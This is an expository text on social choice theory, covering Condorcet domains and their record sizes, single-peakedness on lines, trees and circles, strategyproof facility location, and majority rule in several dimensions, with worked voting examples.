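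Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, recount that John Craven, unaware of all this, made the same conjecture again in 1992. The repetition revived interest in the problem. Fishburn answered with a counterexample for five alternatives and then generalized it to the alternating scheme. For even n, the scheme gives

(n + 3) × 2^(n−3) − (n − 3/2) × C(n − 2, n/2 − 1)

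rankings, where C(p, q) is the number of ways to choose q things from p. With four alternatives this is 14 − 5 = 9, and with eight it is 352 − 130 = 222. For large n, the scheme exceeds 2^(n−1) by a factor roughly proportional to n.

| Alternatives | Single-peaked rankings | Fishburn's scheme | Largest known domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
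| 6 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 7 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 128 | 222 | 224 |
| 9 | 256 | 488 | 492 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,069 | 1,104 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 5,034 | 5,520 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 105,884 | 131,536 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 2,115,186 | 3,155,366 |
| 25 | 16,777,216 | 84,990,640 | 160,316,046 |

The sizes in the last column are proven maxima for up to eight alternatives. For nine or more, they are lower bounds, which a better search could raise.

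Fishburn showed that his alternating scheme does not give the largest cycle-free set of rankings for 16 alternatives. In every ranking of his domain on nine alternatives, he replaced one particular alternative with a block of eight new ones, ordered in any way that his domain on eight allows. This gives 488 × 222 = 108,336 rankings, more than the alternating scheme's 105,884. The new set is still cycle-free. If a triple has two alternatives from the block and one from outside, the outside one is never ranked between the other two. If it has only one from the block, that alternative is ranked against the other two just as the one it replaced was.

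In 2024, Charles Leedham-Green, Klas Markström and Søren Riis showed by computer that the largest domain on eight alternatives has 224 rankings. Surprisingly, this is two more than Fishburn's scheme gives. The domain contains no two opposite rankings, and only four of the eight alternatives ever come first. Among domains that are free of never-middle conditions and include two opposite rankings, a complete search by Alexander Karpov and colleagues found that Fishburn's scheme still gives the largest at nine alternatives. For 34 alternatives, Karpov and Arkadii Slinko had already constructed a larger domain of this kind than Fishburn's scheme gives.

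### How the searches work

With eight alternatives there are 56 triples. We can relabel the alternatives of any Condorcet domain so that it contains the ranking 1, 2, …, 8, which leaves six of the nine never conditions possible for each triple. There are still 6^56 combinations, about 4 × 10^43, and many describe the same domain with different labels.

The program in Zhou and Markström's *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (2025) avoids most of this duplication. It assigns never conditions one triple at a time and writes them as a string of numbers. If relabelling the alternatives would give a string later in a fixed alphabetical order, the program drops the unfinished string and all its possible completions. Storing conditions instead of rankings also saves memory, because the number of triples grows with the cube of the number of alternatives, while a list of rankings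 grows exponentially. Earlier programs had listed every maximal domain on up to seven alternatives. Zhou and Markström completed the lists for three restricted classes on eight alternatives, and for one of these classes on nine and ten.

To find records for more alternatives, Karpov and colleagues used a search that was not exhaustive. They had noticed that the maximum domains on four to seven alternatives each contain two copies of a maximum domain on one alternative fewer. To go from eight alternatives to nine, their program places one copy of a large domain on all the alternatives except i and another on all except j. If the two copies agree where they overlap, they settle 77 of the 84 triples. The other seven contain both i and j, and the program fills them in by trial and error. The search ran on a few thousand processor cores and set new records for nine to 20 alternatives, which the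 team then combined to get records for 21 to 25. From 14 alternatives on, the domains lack the symmetry of the smaller ones, which may mean that the search is no longer finding the largest.

Bei Zhou and Riis had earlier used machine learning to guide a search among domains that allow at least 16 rankings of any five alternatives. They found domains of 1,082 rankings of ten alternatives and 2,349 of eleven, both larger than Fishburn's. The 2026 search, which follows explicit rules, raised these records to 1,104 and 2,452.

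The record domain for 20 alternatives also gives the best known growth rate. If we repeatedly replace one alternative with a copy of that domain, each step adds 19 alternatives and multiplies the number of rankings by 3,155,366, or by about 2.198 per alternative. The maximum size therefore grows at least as fast as about 2.198^n. Ran Raz proved in 2000 that it grows no faster than c^n for some constant c, but nobody has found a value for c. Up to eight alternatives, the maximum equals 4 × 5^((n−3)/2), rounded up. If this formula held for all n, the growth rate would be √5, or about 2.236. At nine alternatives the formula gives 500 but the record is 492, so either the pattern ends there or larger domains remain to be found.

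### What singles out single-peakedness

If single-peaked domains are so far from the largest, why do economists use them so much? Puppe (2017), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, proposes an answer based on three properties that a Condorcet domain may have:

- *Minimal richness*: every alternative comes first in at least one ranking.
- *Connectedness*: one can turn any ranking in the domain into any other by swapping neighbouring alternatives one pair at a time, without leaving the domain.
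- *Maximal width*: the domain contains two opposite rankings.

Puppe proved that a Condorcet domain with all three properties must be single-peaked.

The proof looks at three alternatives x, y and z, in the order in which one of the two opposite rankings has them. The other opposite ranking has them as z, y, x. By connectedness, a series of swaps leads from x, y, z to z, y, x, and there are only two routes:

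- x, y, z → y, x, z → y, z, x → z, y, x
- x, y, z → x, z, y → z, x, y → z, y, x

The domain cannot contain rankings from both routes, because each route already uses the four orders that a Condorcet domain allows for a triple. Minimal richness rules out the second route, on which y is never first, so the domain follows the first route, on which y is never last. The same holds for every triple, so no ranking has a valley on the axis given by the first of the two opposite rankings, and every ranking is therefore single-peaked on that axis.

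None of the three properties can be left out, as these domains on four alternatives show:

| Domain | Rankings | Minimally rich | Connected | Two opposite rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-peaked | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fishburn's scheme | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two beach and two mountain resorts | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Puppe's example | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |

The friends who prefer both beaches to both mountains cannot reach the rankings of those who prefer the reverse by single swaps, because a beach and a mountain would have to change places first. More generally, Gao and Peng (2026) prove in *Coxeter Condorcet Domains*, in a setting that includes rankings as a special case, that a maximal domain is connected exactly when every triple has a never-first or never-last condition. Puppe's example consists of the rankings abcd, bacd, bcad, bcda, bdca, cbad, cbda and dbca.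 Every triple has an alternative that is never last, but no single axis makes all eight rankings single-peaked.

Johnson's limit of 2^(n−1) therefore holds for domains with all three properties. Any larger domain lacks at least one of them, and Fishburn's lacks minimal richness.

Puppe calls the theorem a conditional defence of single-peakedness. A modeller who accepts the three properties and wants consistent majorities in every possible electorate must assume that preferences are single-peaked, but the theorem doesn't show that they are. Puppe (2016), an abridged version of the paper, also points out that if single-peakedness is doubtful in some setting, so is the existence of consistent majorities there. The theorem can explain the historical adoption of single-peakedness only indirectly, since Black and Arrow adopted it more than 60 years earlier. It may better explain why no rival assumption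 has replaced it. The argument's weak point is connectedness, which Puppe considers the most restrictive of the three properties. It excludes societies whose opinions cluster in separate camps, as they do in many real disputes.

### Size and voters' freedom

Researchers seek large domains partly because more rankings seem to leave voters more freedom. By that measure, even the largest domains leave little. With four alternatives, the largest domain contains nine of the 24 possible rankings, which is more than a third. With eight alternatives it contains 224 rankings, or one in 180, and the record for 20 alternatives is about one in 770 billion.

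In the record domains with 20 alternatives, at most six alternatives ever come first, so at least 14 can never be anyone's favourite. The single-peaked domain has a sixth as many rankings, but any of the 20 alternatives can be a favourite.

Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, measure freedom more directly, by the average number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to turn a random ranking into the nearest one in the domain. They rescale this average into a score, outer diversity, which is 0 for a domain with one ranking and 1 for the set of all rankings. Across all 256,895 maximal domains on six alternatives, counting relabelled copies once, size and outer diversity were only weakly correlated (0.345).

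Fishburn's domain, the largest on six alternatives with 45 rankings, scored 0.538, meaning a random voter would have to make about 3.5 swaps. A domain of just 32 rankings had the highest score, 0.649, or about 2.6 swaps. In that domain, every voter puts one particular alternative either first or last, puts a second either first or last among the rest, and so on. Its rankings are spread widely, whereas those of a connected domain lie close together. Similarly, the 224-ranking domain on eight alternatives is less diverse than some with 128.

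For an actual committee, the size of a domain matters less than whether it contains the members' rankings. Nine people hold at most nine different rankings, and those only need to fit into some Condorcet domain, which can be small. People might plausibly agree on a left-to-right order of tax rates, but it is much harder to see why they would treat even-numbered and odd-numbered rates differently, as Fishburn's scheme requires.

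Voters can have far more freedom if the group needs only a winner and not a complete ranking. Suppose there are six alternatives and every voter ranks c first or second. This allows 240 of the 720 rankings, more than five times as many as the largest Condorcet domain. If a majority prefers some x to c, all of its members must rank x first, so x beats every other alternative. If there is no such x and the number of voters is odd, c beats every other alternative. The alternatives below the winner may still form a cycle.

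## Siting a facility on a road network: preferences on trees and circles

Five towns must choose one of themselves as the site of a clinic. The road runs from A through B to C, where it forks to D and E. Each of the 101 voters would most like the clinic in their own town:

| Town | Neighbours | Voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 24 |
| B | A, C | 16 |
| C | B, D, E | 5 |
| D | C | 30 |
| E | C | 26 |

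If everyone prefers towns nearer home along each road, no left-to-right ordering of the towns makes all these voters' preferences single-peaked. Voters in D and E put C second, so C would have to be directly between D and E. But then A, B and C, the three best towns for voters in A, would not be next to each other. Majority voting still has a clear winner, C, which is the smallest town.

### Demange's theorem

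A road network is a *tree* if exactly one route connects any two towns. A voter's ranking is *single-peaked on a tree* if, along every route leading away from the voter's favourite town, each town ranks above the next. Equivalently, for every k, the voter's k best towns form a connected part of the network. On a tree without forks, this is ordinary single-peakedness.

A voter in D must rank D first, C second and B above A, but may put E anywhere after C. Of the 120 rankings of the five towns, 28 fit this network, compared with 16 on a line. If the only roads were those joining C to the other four towns, the network would be a star, and the 48 rankings that put C first or second would fit. Elkind and colleagues suggest trees for politics too, because a left-to-right order can fail at the extremes. For example, it is hard to say whether a party focused on the environment is further left than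 one focused on women's rights, but a tree can put each on its own branch.

Demange (1982) proved that an odd number of voters whose rankings are single-peaked on a tree always have a Condorcet winner. To prove this, we hold a vote between each pair of neighbouring towns and draw an arrow along the road towards the winner. We then start at any town and follow the arrows. A tree has no loops, so the walk never returns to a town it has left, and it must end at a town c that beats all its neighbours.

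Let d be any other town, and let x be the first town on the way from c to d. If x is d itself, we already know that c beats d. Otherwise, a majority prefers c to x, and everyone in that majority also prefers c to d. If one of them preferred d, that voter would rank x below both c and d, which single-peakedness rules out because x lies between them. So c beats d.

In the example, B beats A by 77 to 24, and C beats B by 61 to 40, D by 71 to 30 and E by 75 to 26. In a vote between two neighbouring towns, people back the one on their favourite's side of the road joining them, so only voters' favourites matter. The winner is the town from which no single road leads to more than half of the voters' favourites. C wins because the roads out of it lead to the favourites of 40, 30 and 26 of the 101 voters.

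With an even number of voters, there is at least a weak Condorcet winner. Elkind and colleagues also report that if voters may hold any ranking that fits the tree, allowing even one ranking that does not fit makes it possible to have no winner.

### A winner without a ranking

Suppose that a hub c has roads to x, y and z, and that three voters rank the sites as follows:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
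| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | c | c | c |
| Second | x | y | z |
| Third | y | z | x |
| Worst | z | x | y |

All three rankings are single-peaked on the star, and c beats every other town unanimously. Among the other three, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one. Single-peakedness on a tree does not restrict how voters compare places on different branches, so the same cycle can arise around any town with three or more neighbours. Lines are therefore the only trees that guarantee a transitive majority relation.

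This matters if the group needs a reserve site. If c floods, the remaining three sites have no Condorcet winner. On a line, we can remove any alternative and the rest will still have a Condorcet winner. On a tree, the same is true if we remove a town at the end of a road, or one with only two neighbours, since we can then join those neighbours directly.

The cycle also arises only if voters care about something besides distance. Suppose that everyone lives in one of the towns, every town is a possible site, and people compare sites only by road distance. Let c be the winning town, and let x be a town nearer to c than y is. Everyone who lives at least as near to y as to x lives along the same road out of c, and no road out of c leads to more than half of the voters. So x beats y, and the majority ranks towns at different distances from c from nearest to farthest.

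Schummer and Vohra (2001), in *Strategy-proof Location on a Network*, point out that some people might want a public facility near their workplace instead of their home. Their preferences can still be single-peaked if the workplace is simply their favourite site. But a commuter who would be happy with a clinic near home or near work, and unhappy with one halfway between, does not have single-peaked preferences.

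### Honest voting on a tree

Choosing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof on a tree for the same reason as on a line. Vannucci notes that the rule also resists coordinated misreporting by groups of voters. If people care only about distance, the winner also minimizes total distance, since moving the clinic away from it lengthens the journey for more than half of the voters. The same rule can therefore be both strategyproof and efficient on a tree, as *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms on Discrete Trees* (2021) observes.

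*A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) studies another family of rules. Each rule fixes a town at the end of a road and chooses the place nearest to it in the smallest connected part of the network that contains all the voters' favourites. If the fixed town is A and the voters' favourites are D and E, the clinic goes to C. On a line, the rule picks the leftmost or rightmost favourite, depending on which end is fixed.

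They prove that if any town can be a voter's favourite, all these rules are strategyproof exactly when every permitted ranking is single-peaked on the tree. To see why single-peakedness is necessary, suppose that one voter's favourite is D, everyone else's is C, and the rule again favours A. The clinic goes to C. If the D voter prefers B to C, contrary to single-peakedness, they can move the clinic to B by claiming that B is their favourite.

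Schummer and Vohra describe all the strategyproof rules that allow every location to win, assuming the facility can stand anywhere along the roads and people care only about distance. Along each route, the rule must act like one of Moulin's medians with phantom votes, though it may give some voters more weight than others. Where two routes overlap, their medians must not contradict each other. The rule then selects the one point that the median on every route through it chooses.

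### A meeting on a 24-hour clock

Three colleagues in different time zones must choose a time for a daily call. Each wants it as close as possible to a favourite time, counting hours the shorter way round the clock:

| Favourite time | Hours from 00:00 | Hours from 08:00 | Hours from 16:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 02:00 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 10:00 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 18:00 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

These rankings produce Condorcet's cycle, in which majorities prefer 00:00 to 08:00, 08:00 to 16:00, and 16:00 to 00:00. So majorities can cycle on a circle even when people care only about distance.

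*Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle* (Peters and Lackner, 2020) defines a ranking as single-peaked on a circle if cutting the circle at some point gives a line on which the ranking is single-peaked. Different voters may need different cuts. Equivalently, each voter's k best alternatives form an unbroken arc for every k. With m alternatives there are m possible favourites, and the arc can then grow in either direction at each step until one alternative is left, which gives m × 2^(m−2) rankings. The condition therefore allows all six rankings of three alternatives, but only 40 of the 120 rankings of five.

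If everyone ranks the same time last, say 03:00, we can cut the clock there. Their preferences are then single-peaked on a line, and the median voter theorem applies again. This condition may well hold for an office in one city, but probably not for a company with staff on three continents.

A circle can also represent disagreement about whether something is good or bad. A ranking that is single-peaked on a circle stays single-peaked on it when reversed, because the part of the circle outside an arc is also an arc. So if some residents want a facility near them and others want it far away, we can join the ends of their road into a circle that fits both groups. A circle also fits voters who prefer both political extremes to the centre. Peters and Lackner mention an analysis by Andranik Tangian that arranged the parties in Germany's 2017 election in a horseshoe.

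### What the circle still provides

Preferences that are single-peaked on a circle can produce any majority relation. Suppose that a, b, c and d lie in that order around the circle. Two voters with the rankings b, a, c, d and d, a, c, b both prefer a to c but disagree on every other pair of alternatives, so their votes there cancel out. Peters and Lackner construct two such voters for any pair of alternatives. To produce a given majority relation, they combine enough of these pairs of voters and add one more voter if the total must be odd.

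A computer can quickly check whether a set of ballots is single-peaked on some circle. If so, it can also quickly find winners under some rules that are otherwise hard to compute, including several for electing committees. Young's rule, for example, chooses the alternative that would become a Condorcet winner after removing the fewest voters. For a given alternative a, the options that a voter prefers to a form an arc that starts beside a and runs either clockwise or anticlockwise. Among voters whose arcs run the same way, it is best to remove those with the longest arcs first, so we only need to choose how many to remove from each group. With 50 voters in each group, that means checking 2,601 combinations instead of about 10^30 sets of voters.

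Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible, is as hard to compute on a circle as it is for unrestricted preferences. Moulin proved in 1988 that, when preferences are unrestricted, any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one will sometimes give a voter a better result if they abstain. Peters and Lackner show that this remains true on a circle with four or more alternatives.

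### Dictators and lotteries

The median fails on a 24-hour clock because it depends on where we cut the circle to make a line. With favourites at 00:00, 08:00 and 16:00, each of the three is the median for some cut. Fixing the cut in advance, say at midnight, lets people gain by lying. If the favourites are 01:00, 12:00 and 15:00, the median is 12:00, eleven hours from the first person's favourite. By reporting 23:00, that person moves the median to 15:00, ten hours from their favourite.

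Schummer and Vohra prove that if all the favourites lie on a loop and people care only about distance, a deterministic, strategyproof rule that allows every location to win must always choose the same person's favourite. Any short arc of the loop is like a line, so the rule must act like a median there. The short arcs overlap all the way round, so their medians must agree, and a group that can pull the outcome clockwise on one arc can do so on every arc. The outcome is therefore always somebody's favourite, and a further argument shows that it is always the same person's.

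If the five towns build a road from D to E, they create a loop through C, and a strategyproof rule must put one person in charge of it. If that person's favourite site is on the loop, the clinic goes there. If their favourite site is on the road to A, the clinic goes somewhere between that site and C, and the other voters can influence where. Schummer and Vohra compare this to a city with ring roads. One person chooses a location in the city or names a suburb, and if they name a suburb, everyone helps to choose the spot.

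A lottery can avoid a permanent dictator. The simplest one draws a voter at random and puts the facility at that voter's favourite location. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) explains that this is strategyproof on any network, because a voter's report matters only if that voter is drawn. But with n voters, the expected total distance from voters to the facility can be up to 2 − 2/n times the minimum.

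On a circle with an odd number of voters, giving each favourite a probability proportional to the arc facing it is usually better than a simple draw with equal chances. With three voters, that arc is the one between the other two favourites. If the favourites are 00:00, 02:00 and 09:00, the arcs facing them are 7, 15 and 2 hours long. The expected total distance is then about 10.2 hours, compared with 12 for the simple draw and a minimum of 9. Reshef Meir proved that this lottery is strategyproof. In the worst case for three voters, its expected total is 1.25 times the minimum, compared with 1.33 for the simple draw. For five voters, Farjoun finds a worst case of about 1.34, compared with 1.6, in *Strategyproof Facility Location for Five Agents on a Circle using PCD* (2025).

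The best possible lottery is unknown, but in *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs*, Rogowski and Dziubiński (2026) show that for three voters on a circle, its worst-case ratio lies between 1.059 and 1.108. They used search procedures developed by language models and checked the results with exact arithmetic. These bounds mean that some inefficiency is unavoidable on a circle, even with lotteries, but for three voters it need not be large.

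### Voters on a tree

We can also put the voters, instead of the alternatives, on a tree. A profile is *single-crossing on a tree* if, for every pair of alternatives, the voters who prefer one form a connected part of the tree, and so do those who prefer the other. *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* (Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko, 2015) gives an example with a central voter who ranks four alternatives in the order a, b, c, d. The other three voters each swap one adjacent pair in this ranking, giving a, c, b, d; a, b, d, c; and b, a, c, d.

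Here the whole majority relation is transitive and matches the central voter's ranking. Such a voter exists whenever the number of voters is odd. For each pair of alternatives, the majority forms a connected part of the tree, and any two majorities share a voter. If every two of these connected parts overlap, they all have a point in common, so some voter belongs to every majority.

If the central voter leaves, the majority ranking is still a, b, c, d, but none of the remaining voters holds it. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing Property* (2015) proves that when voters may choose any ranking from a set, an odd-sized group always has a representative voter only if the set is single-crossing on a line or consists of four rankings arranged in a particular square.

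### Street grids and median graphs

Trees and rectangular street grids are *median graphs*. For any three points in such a network, exactly one point lies on a shortest route between each pair. On a 24-hour clock, 00:00, 08:00 and 16:00 have no such point. Clearwater and colleagues show that the majority relation is transitive for an odd number of voters if they can be placed on a median graph so that anyone on a shortest route between two voters shares every preference those two have in common.

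Placing the alternatives on a median graph guarantees less. Take the four corners of a city block, and suppose that voters rank the corner opposite their favourite last:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | South-west | South-east | North-west |
| Second | South-east | North-east | North-east |
| Third | North-west | South-west | South-west |
| Worst | North-east | North-west | South-east |

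South-west is the median of the three favourites and beats both of its neighbours, but it loses to north-east by two votes to one. North-east loses to south-east, which loses to south-west, so there is no Condorcet winner.

The group can still choose the median by taking one vote between east and west and another between north and south. *The structure of strategy-proof social choice* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) extends single-peakedness to any set of alternatives with a suitable notion of betweenness, and shows that median spaces, which generalize median graphs, allow strategyproof rules of this kind. No single voter can gain by lying about their favourite corner, but voters 2 and 3 can gain by lying together. If both claim to want north-east, the group chooses it instead of south-west, and both prefer that result.

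## Setting two budgets at once: majority rule in several dimensions

A committee of three must set next year's budgets for parks and roads. We can write each proposal as a pair of numbers, the change from this year in the parks budget and then in the roads budget, in millions. Member 1 wants (0, 0), member 2 wants (6, 0) and member 3 wants (0, 6). If we plot the proposals on a graph, each member prefers whichever is closer to their own favourite:

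| Proposal | Distance from member 1 | Distance from member 2 | Distance from member 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

Members 2 and 3 prefer (3, 3) to (2, 2), members 1 and 2 prefer (3, 0) to (3, 3), and members 1 and 3 prefer (2, 2) to (3, 0). This is Condorcet's cycle, even though every member's preferences on either budget alone are single-peaked.

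### Preferences as distances

The *spatial model* of voting treats alternatives as points in a space, often with one dimension for each issue. Each voter has an *ideal point*, the position they like best. Voters have *Euclidean preferences* if they rank alternatives by straight-line distance from their ideal points, closest first. In two dimensions, a voter with these preferences prefers x to y when their ideal point is on x's side of the line that bisects the segment between x and y at right angles.

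If preferences are Euclidean, a million for parks matters as much as a million for roads, and how much someone wants to spend on one doesn't depend on what the committee spends on the other. A much weaker assumption is that preferences are *star-shaped*, meaning that moving a proposal straight towards a voter's ideal point always makes it better for them. On a line, this is single-peakedness. Suppose a voter's ideal is to split a budget 50, 30 and 20 per cent among three services. If their preferences are star-shaped, they prefer 70, 20, 10 to 90, 10, 0, because the first lies halfway between the second and their ideal. But they may rank 70, 20, 10 and 30, 20, 50 either way.

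In the committee of three, every possible proposal has some majority that wants to replace it. If a proposal is not on the line through two members' ideal points, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both points, so both members will vote for the change. No point is on all three such lines, so every proposal is off at least one of them.

### Plott's symmetry condition

Now suppose that a committee has five members, who want (2, 2), (0, 0), (5, 5), (0, 4) and (4, 0). The proposal (2, 2) beats every other. The members who want (0, 0) and (5, 5) are on exactly opposite sides of it, and so are those who want (0, 4) and (4, 0). Any move away from (2, 2) is therefore worse for at least one member of each pair, as well as for the member in the middle, so at least three of the five vote against it.

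The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that an unbeaten point requires this kind of symmetry. If an odd number of voters have Euclidean preferences and no two share an ideal point, a point is unbeaten exactly when it is one voter's ideal point and the others pair off on opposite sides of it. The majority then ranks all alternatives by their distance from that point, so the whole majority relation is transitive.

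A small change in what one member wants can destroy the symmetry. If the member who wants (5, 5) wants (5, 4) instead, (2.2, 1.75) beats (2, 2) with the votes of the members who want (0, 0), (5, 4) and (4, 0), and every other proposal can be beaten too. Any shift off the line through (2, 2) and (5, 5) has this effect, though after a smaller shift the proposals that beat (2, 2) lie closer to it. Moving the same member from (5, 5) to (9, 9) would leave (2, 2) unbeaten, because only the direction from the centre matters.

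McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extend this requirement to larger electorates, treated as a continuous distribution of voters. With Euclidean preferences, their condition is that any cone with its tip at the unbeaten point contains the same share of voters as the opposite cone. A perfectly symmetric bell-shaped distribution of voters meets this condition, but there is no reason to expect a real electorate to be exactly symmetric.

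The older conditions for consistent majorities do not help either. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, showed that even modest differences in taste violate them when people choose in several dimensions. He thought the conditions were probably about as restrictive, for most purposes, as complete unanimity.

### Many issues, one disagreement

If the voters' ideal points all lie on one line, a Condorcet winner exists however many issues there are. Suppose all three committee members want to spend twice as much on parks as on roads and disagree only about the total. If their ideal points for parks and roads, in millions, are (0, 0), (2, 1) and (6, 3), then (2, 1) beats every other pair of budgets, including those that do not follow the two-to-one ratio.

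The French economist Jean-Michel Grandmont generalized this in 1978. He called preferences *intermediate* if, whenever two voters both prefer x to y, so does every voter positioned between them. Euclidean preferences are intermediate because if two voters are on x's side of the dividing line, everyone between them is too. Grandmont showed that if every line through one voter's position (or every plane, in three dimensions) has half the other voters on each side, the majority's ranking is the same as that voter's.

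If the voters lie on a line, the middle one always meets this condition when their number is odd, and Grandmont's theorem reduces to the single-crossing result from the income tax vote. If they are spread over a plane, the condition requires a symmetry like Plott's. Whether majority rule is consistent therefore depends on the number of independent ways voters differ, which can be far smaller than the number of issues. Researchers have tried to estimate this number for the US Congress from its members' votes.

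### What McKelvey and Schofield proved

In the original committee of three, someone who controls the agenda can lead the members a long way from where they started:

| Vote | Current proposal | New proposal | Members in favour of the new one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | (3, 3) | (3, −2) | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | (3, −2) | (7, 3) | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | (7, 3) | (−6, 3) | 1 and 3 |
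| 5 | (−6, 3) | (3, 11) | 2 and 3 |

The new proposal wins every vote, yet all three members like the final outcome less than (2, 2).

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that such agendas almost always exist. If voters have Euclidean preferences and no point is unbeaten, then for any two points x and y, a finite series of alternatives leads from x to y, with each beating the one before. His 1979 paper, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide even locally.

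Miller explains why the result holds in two dimensions. Unless Plott's symmetry condition is met, every point loses to some point further from the centre of the electorate. A series of votes can therefore move outwards to a point so remote that the target y beats it, and one more vote then leads to y.

The name "McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem" covers two different results. Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem concerns continuous paths, along which policy changes gradually and a majority supports each small change. The path in the table instead jumps back and forth across the triangle formed by the members' ideal points. Miller notes that in two dimensions a continuous path essentially cannot leave the set of alternatives that no other alternative improves on for everyone. In this example, that set is the triangle.

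McKelvey showed that a path exists, but did not show that committees follow it. For the chair to lead a committee along the path, the chair must know everyone's preferences and be free to propose anything, and the members must vote at each step without looking ahead. If members 1 and 2 realized at the fourth vote that (−6, 3) would lead to (3, 11), they would keep (7, 3), which they both prefer to (3, 11) and could defend at the fifth vote.

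### How far majorities are likely to stray

A *median line* has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. Under Plott's condition, all the median lines meet at one point. When they don't, the size of the smallest circle that touches or crosses all of them, called the *yolk*, measures how far the electorate is from Plott's symmetry. For the committee of three, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle, with its centre at (1.76, 1.76) and a radius of 1.76.

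A proposal that beats another can be at most two radii further from the yolk's centre. Each vote can therefore move this committee's choice at most about 3.5 million further out, and getting from (2, 2) to a point 100 million from the centre would take at least 29 votes. A single vote can bring the choice back, because any proposal beats all those more than two radii further out. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude that the agenda setter has less power when the yolk is smaller, and that plausible agendas will probably lead to outcomes near the centre.

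In simulations, the yolk shrinks as the number of voters grows. With several hundred randomly placed ideal points, its radius is about a quarter of that for most small groups. But this depends on voters not forming separate camps. In Miller's example, 435 legislators form clusters of 218 and 217, much like the modern US House of Representatives. The yolk is much larger and sits against the inner edge of the majority's cluster. If one legislator changed sides, it would jump to the other cluster.

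Miller had also proposed a way to narrow down the likely outcomes. One alternative *covers* another if it beats it and also beats everything the other one beats. A candidate therefore has little reason to adopt a covered position, since the one that covers it would do at least as well against any opponent. The *uncovered set* contains the alternatives that nothing covers, and each of these beats every other alternative either directly or through one intermediate step. McKelvey proved in 1986 that the set lies within four radii of the yolk's centre, and Miller's computations suggest that it usually extends only 2 to 2.5 radii from the centre. This area is tiny for a large, evenly spread electorate, but for our committee of three the four-radius limit is no help because it takes in the whole triangle.

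### One budget at a time

The committee could instead vote on parks and roads separately. The members want 0, 6 and 0 for parks and 0, 0 and 6 for roads, so both medians are 0. The outcome is therefore (0, 0), which is what member 1 wants. Members 2 and 3 would both prefer (1, 1), but they cannot get it if the rules forbid changing both budgets in one motion.

In 1979, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle called such an outcome a *structure-induced equilibrium*. It is stable because the rules limit what people can propose, even though some majority would prefer a different outcome. Legislatures have many such rules, including the requirement that an amendment stick to the subject of the bill.

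The result depends on how the rules divide up the question. Suppose the committee votes first on the total of the two changes and then on the parks figure minus the roads figure. Members 1, 2 and 3 want totals of 0, 6 and 6, and differences of 0, 6 and −6. The medians are 6 and 0, which give (3, 3), midway between what members 2 and 3 want. Whoever defines the issues therefore has some of the power that a chair gets from setting the order of votes, and the losers have a reason to try to change the rules.

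Taking the median on each budget is strategyproof when preferences are Euclidean. As with a single tax rate, a member cannot bring either median closer to their favourite by lying, and moving either one further away makes the outcome worse for them. But two members can gain by lying together, as on the street grid. If members 2 and 3 both claim to want (3, 3), they get it. With three budgets, there can even be another outcome that everyone prefers to the medians. If the members' ideal points are (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6), the medians are all 0, but everyone would prefer (2, 2, 2).

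The rule is also no longer strategyproof if how much a member wants to spend on one budget depends on the other, as when someone wants a bus depot only if the town also buys buses. The economist Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that if voters may have such preferences, even fairly simple ones, every strategyproof rule whose outcomes vary in at least two dimensions is a dictatorship.

The medians may also fail to add up to a fixed total. If the three members above had exactly 6 million to divide, choosing the medians would leave it all unspent. Rupert Freeman and colleagues solved this with *moving phantoms*. As in Moulin's rules, they take the median of the members' votes and some phantom votes for each budget, but they raise all the phantoms together until the medians add up to the required total. In the example, each budget gets 2 million. The method is strategyproof if members judge a proposal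 by adding up how far each budget is from what they want.

### Supermajorities

A committee can also make change harder. If our committee of three requires unanimity, no alternative can replace a point inside the triangle, because moving away from it always makes someone worse off. Joseph Greenberg found in 1979 how large a majority is needed in general. With n voters and d dimensions, there is always an unbeaten point if a change requires more than

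d/(d + 1) × n

votes. That is more than half the voters on a line, two-thirds in two dimensions and three-quarters in three.

The two-dimensional case has a short proof when preferences are Euclidean. Suppose a change needs k votes, where k is more than two-thirds of the n voters. Every group of k voters leaves out fewer than a third of the voters, so any three such groups have a member in common. For each group, consider the smallest convex region that contains all its members' ideal points. Any three of these regions share a point, so by Helly's theorem some point x lies in all of them. If k voters preferred another point y to x, their ideal points would all be on y's side of the line halfway between x and y, and so would their region. But that region contains x, which is on the other side of the line, so no change from x can get k votes.

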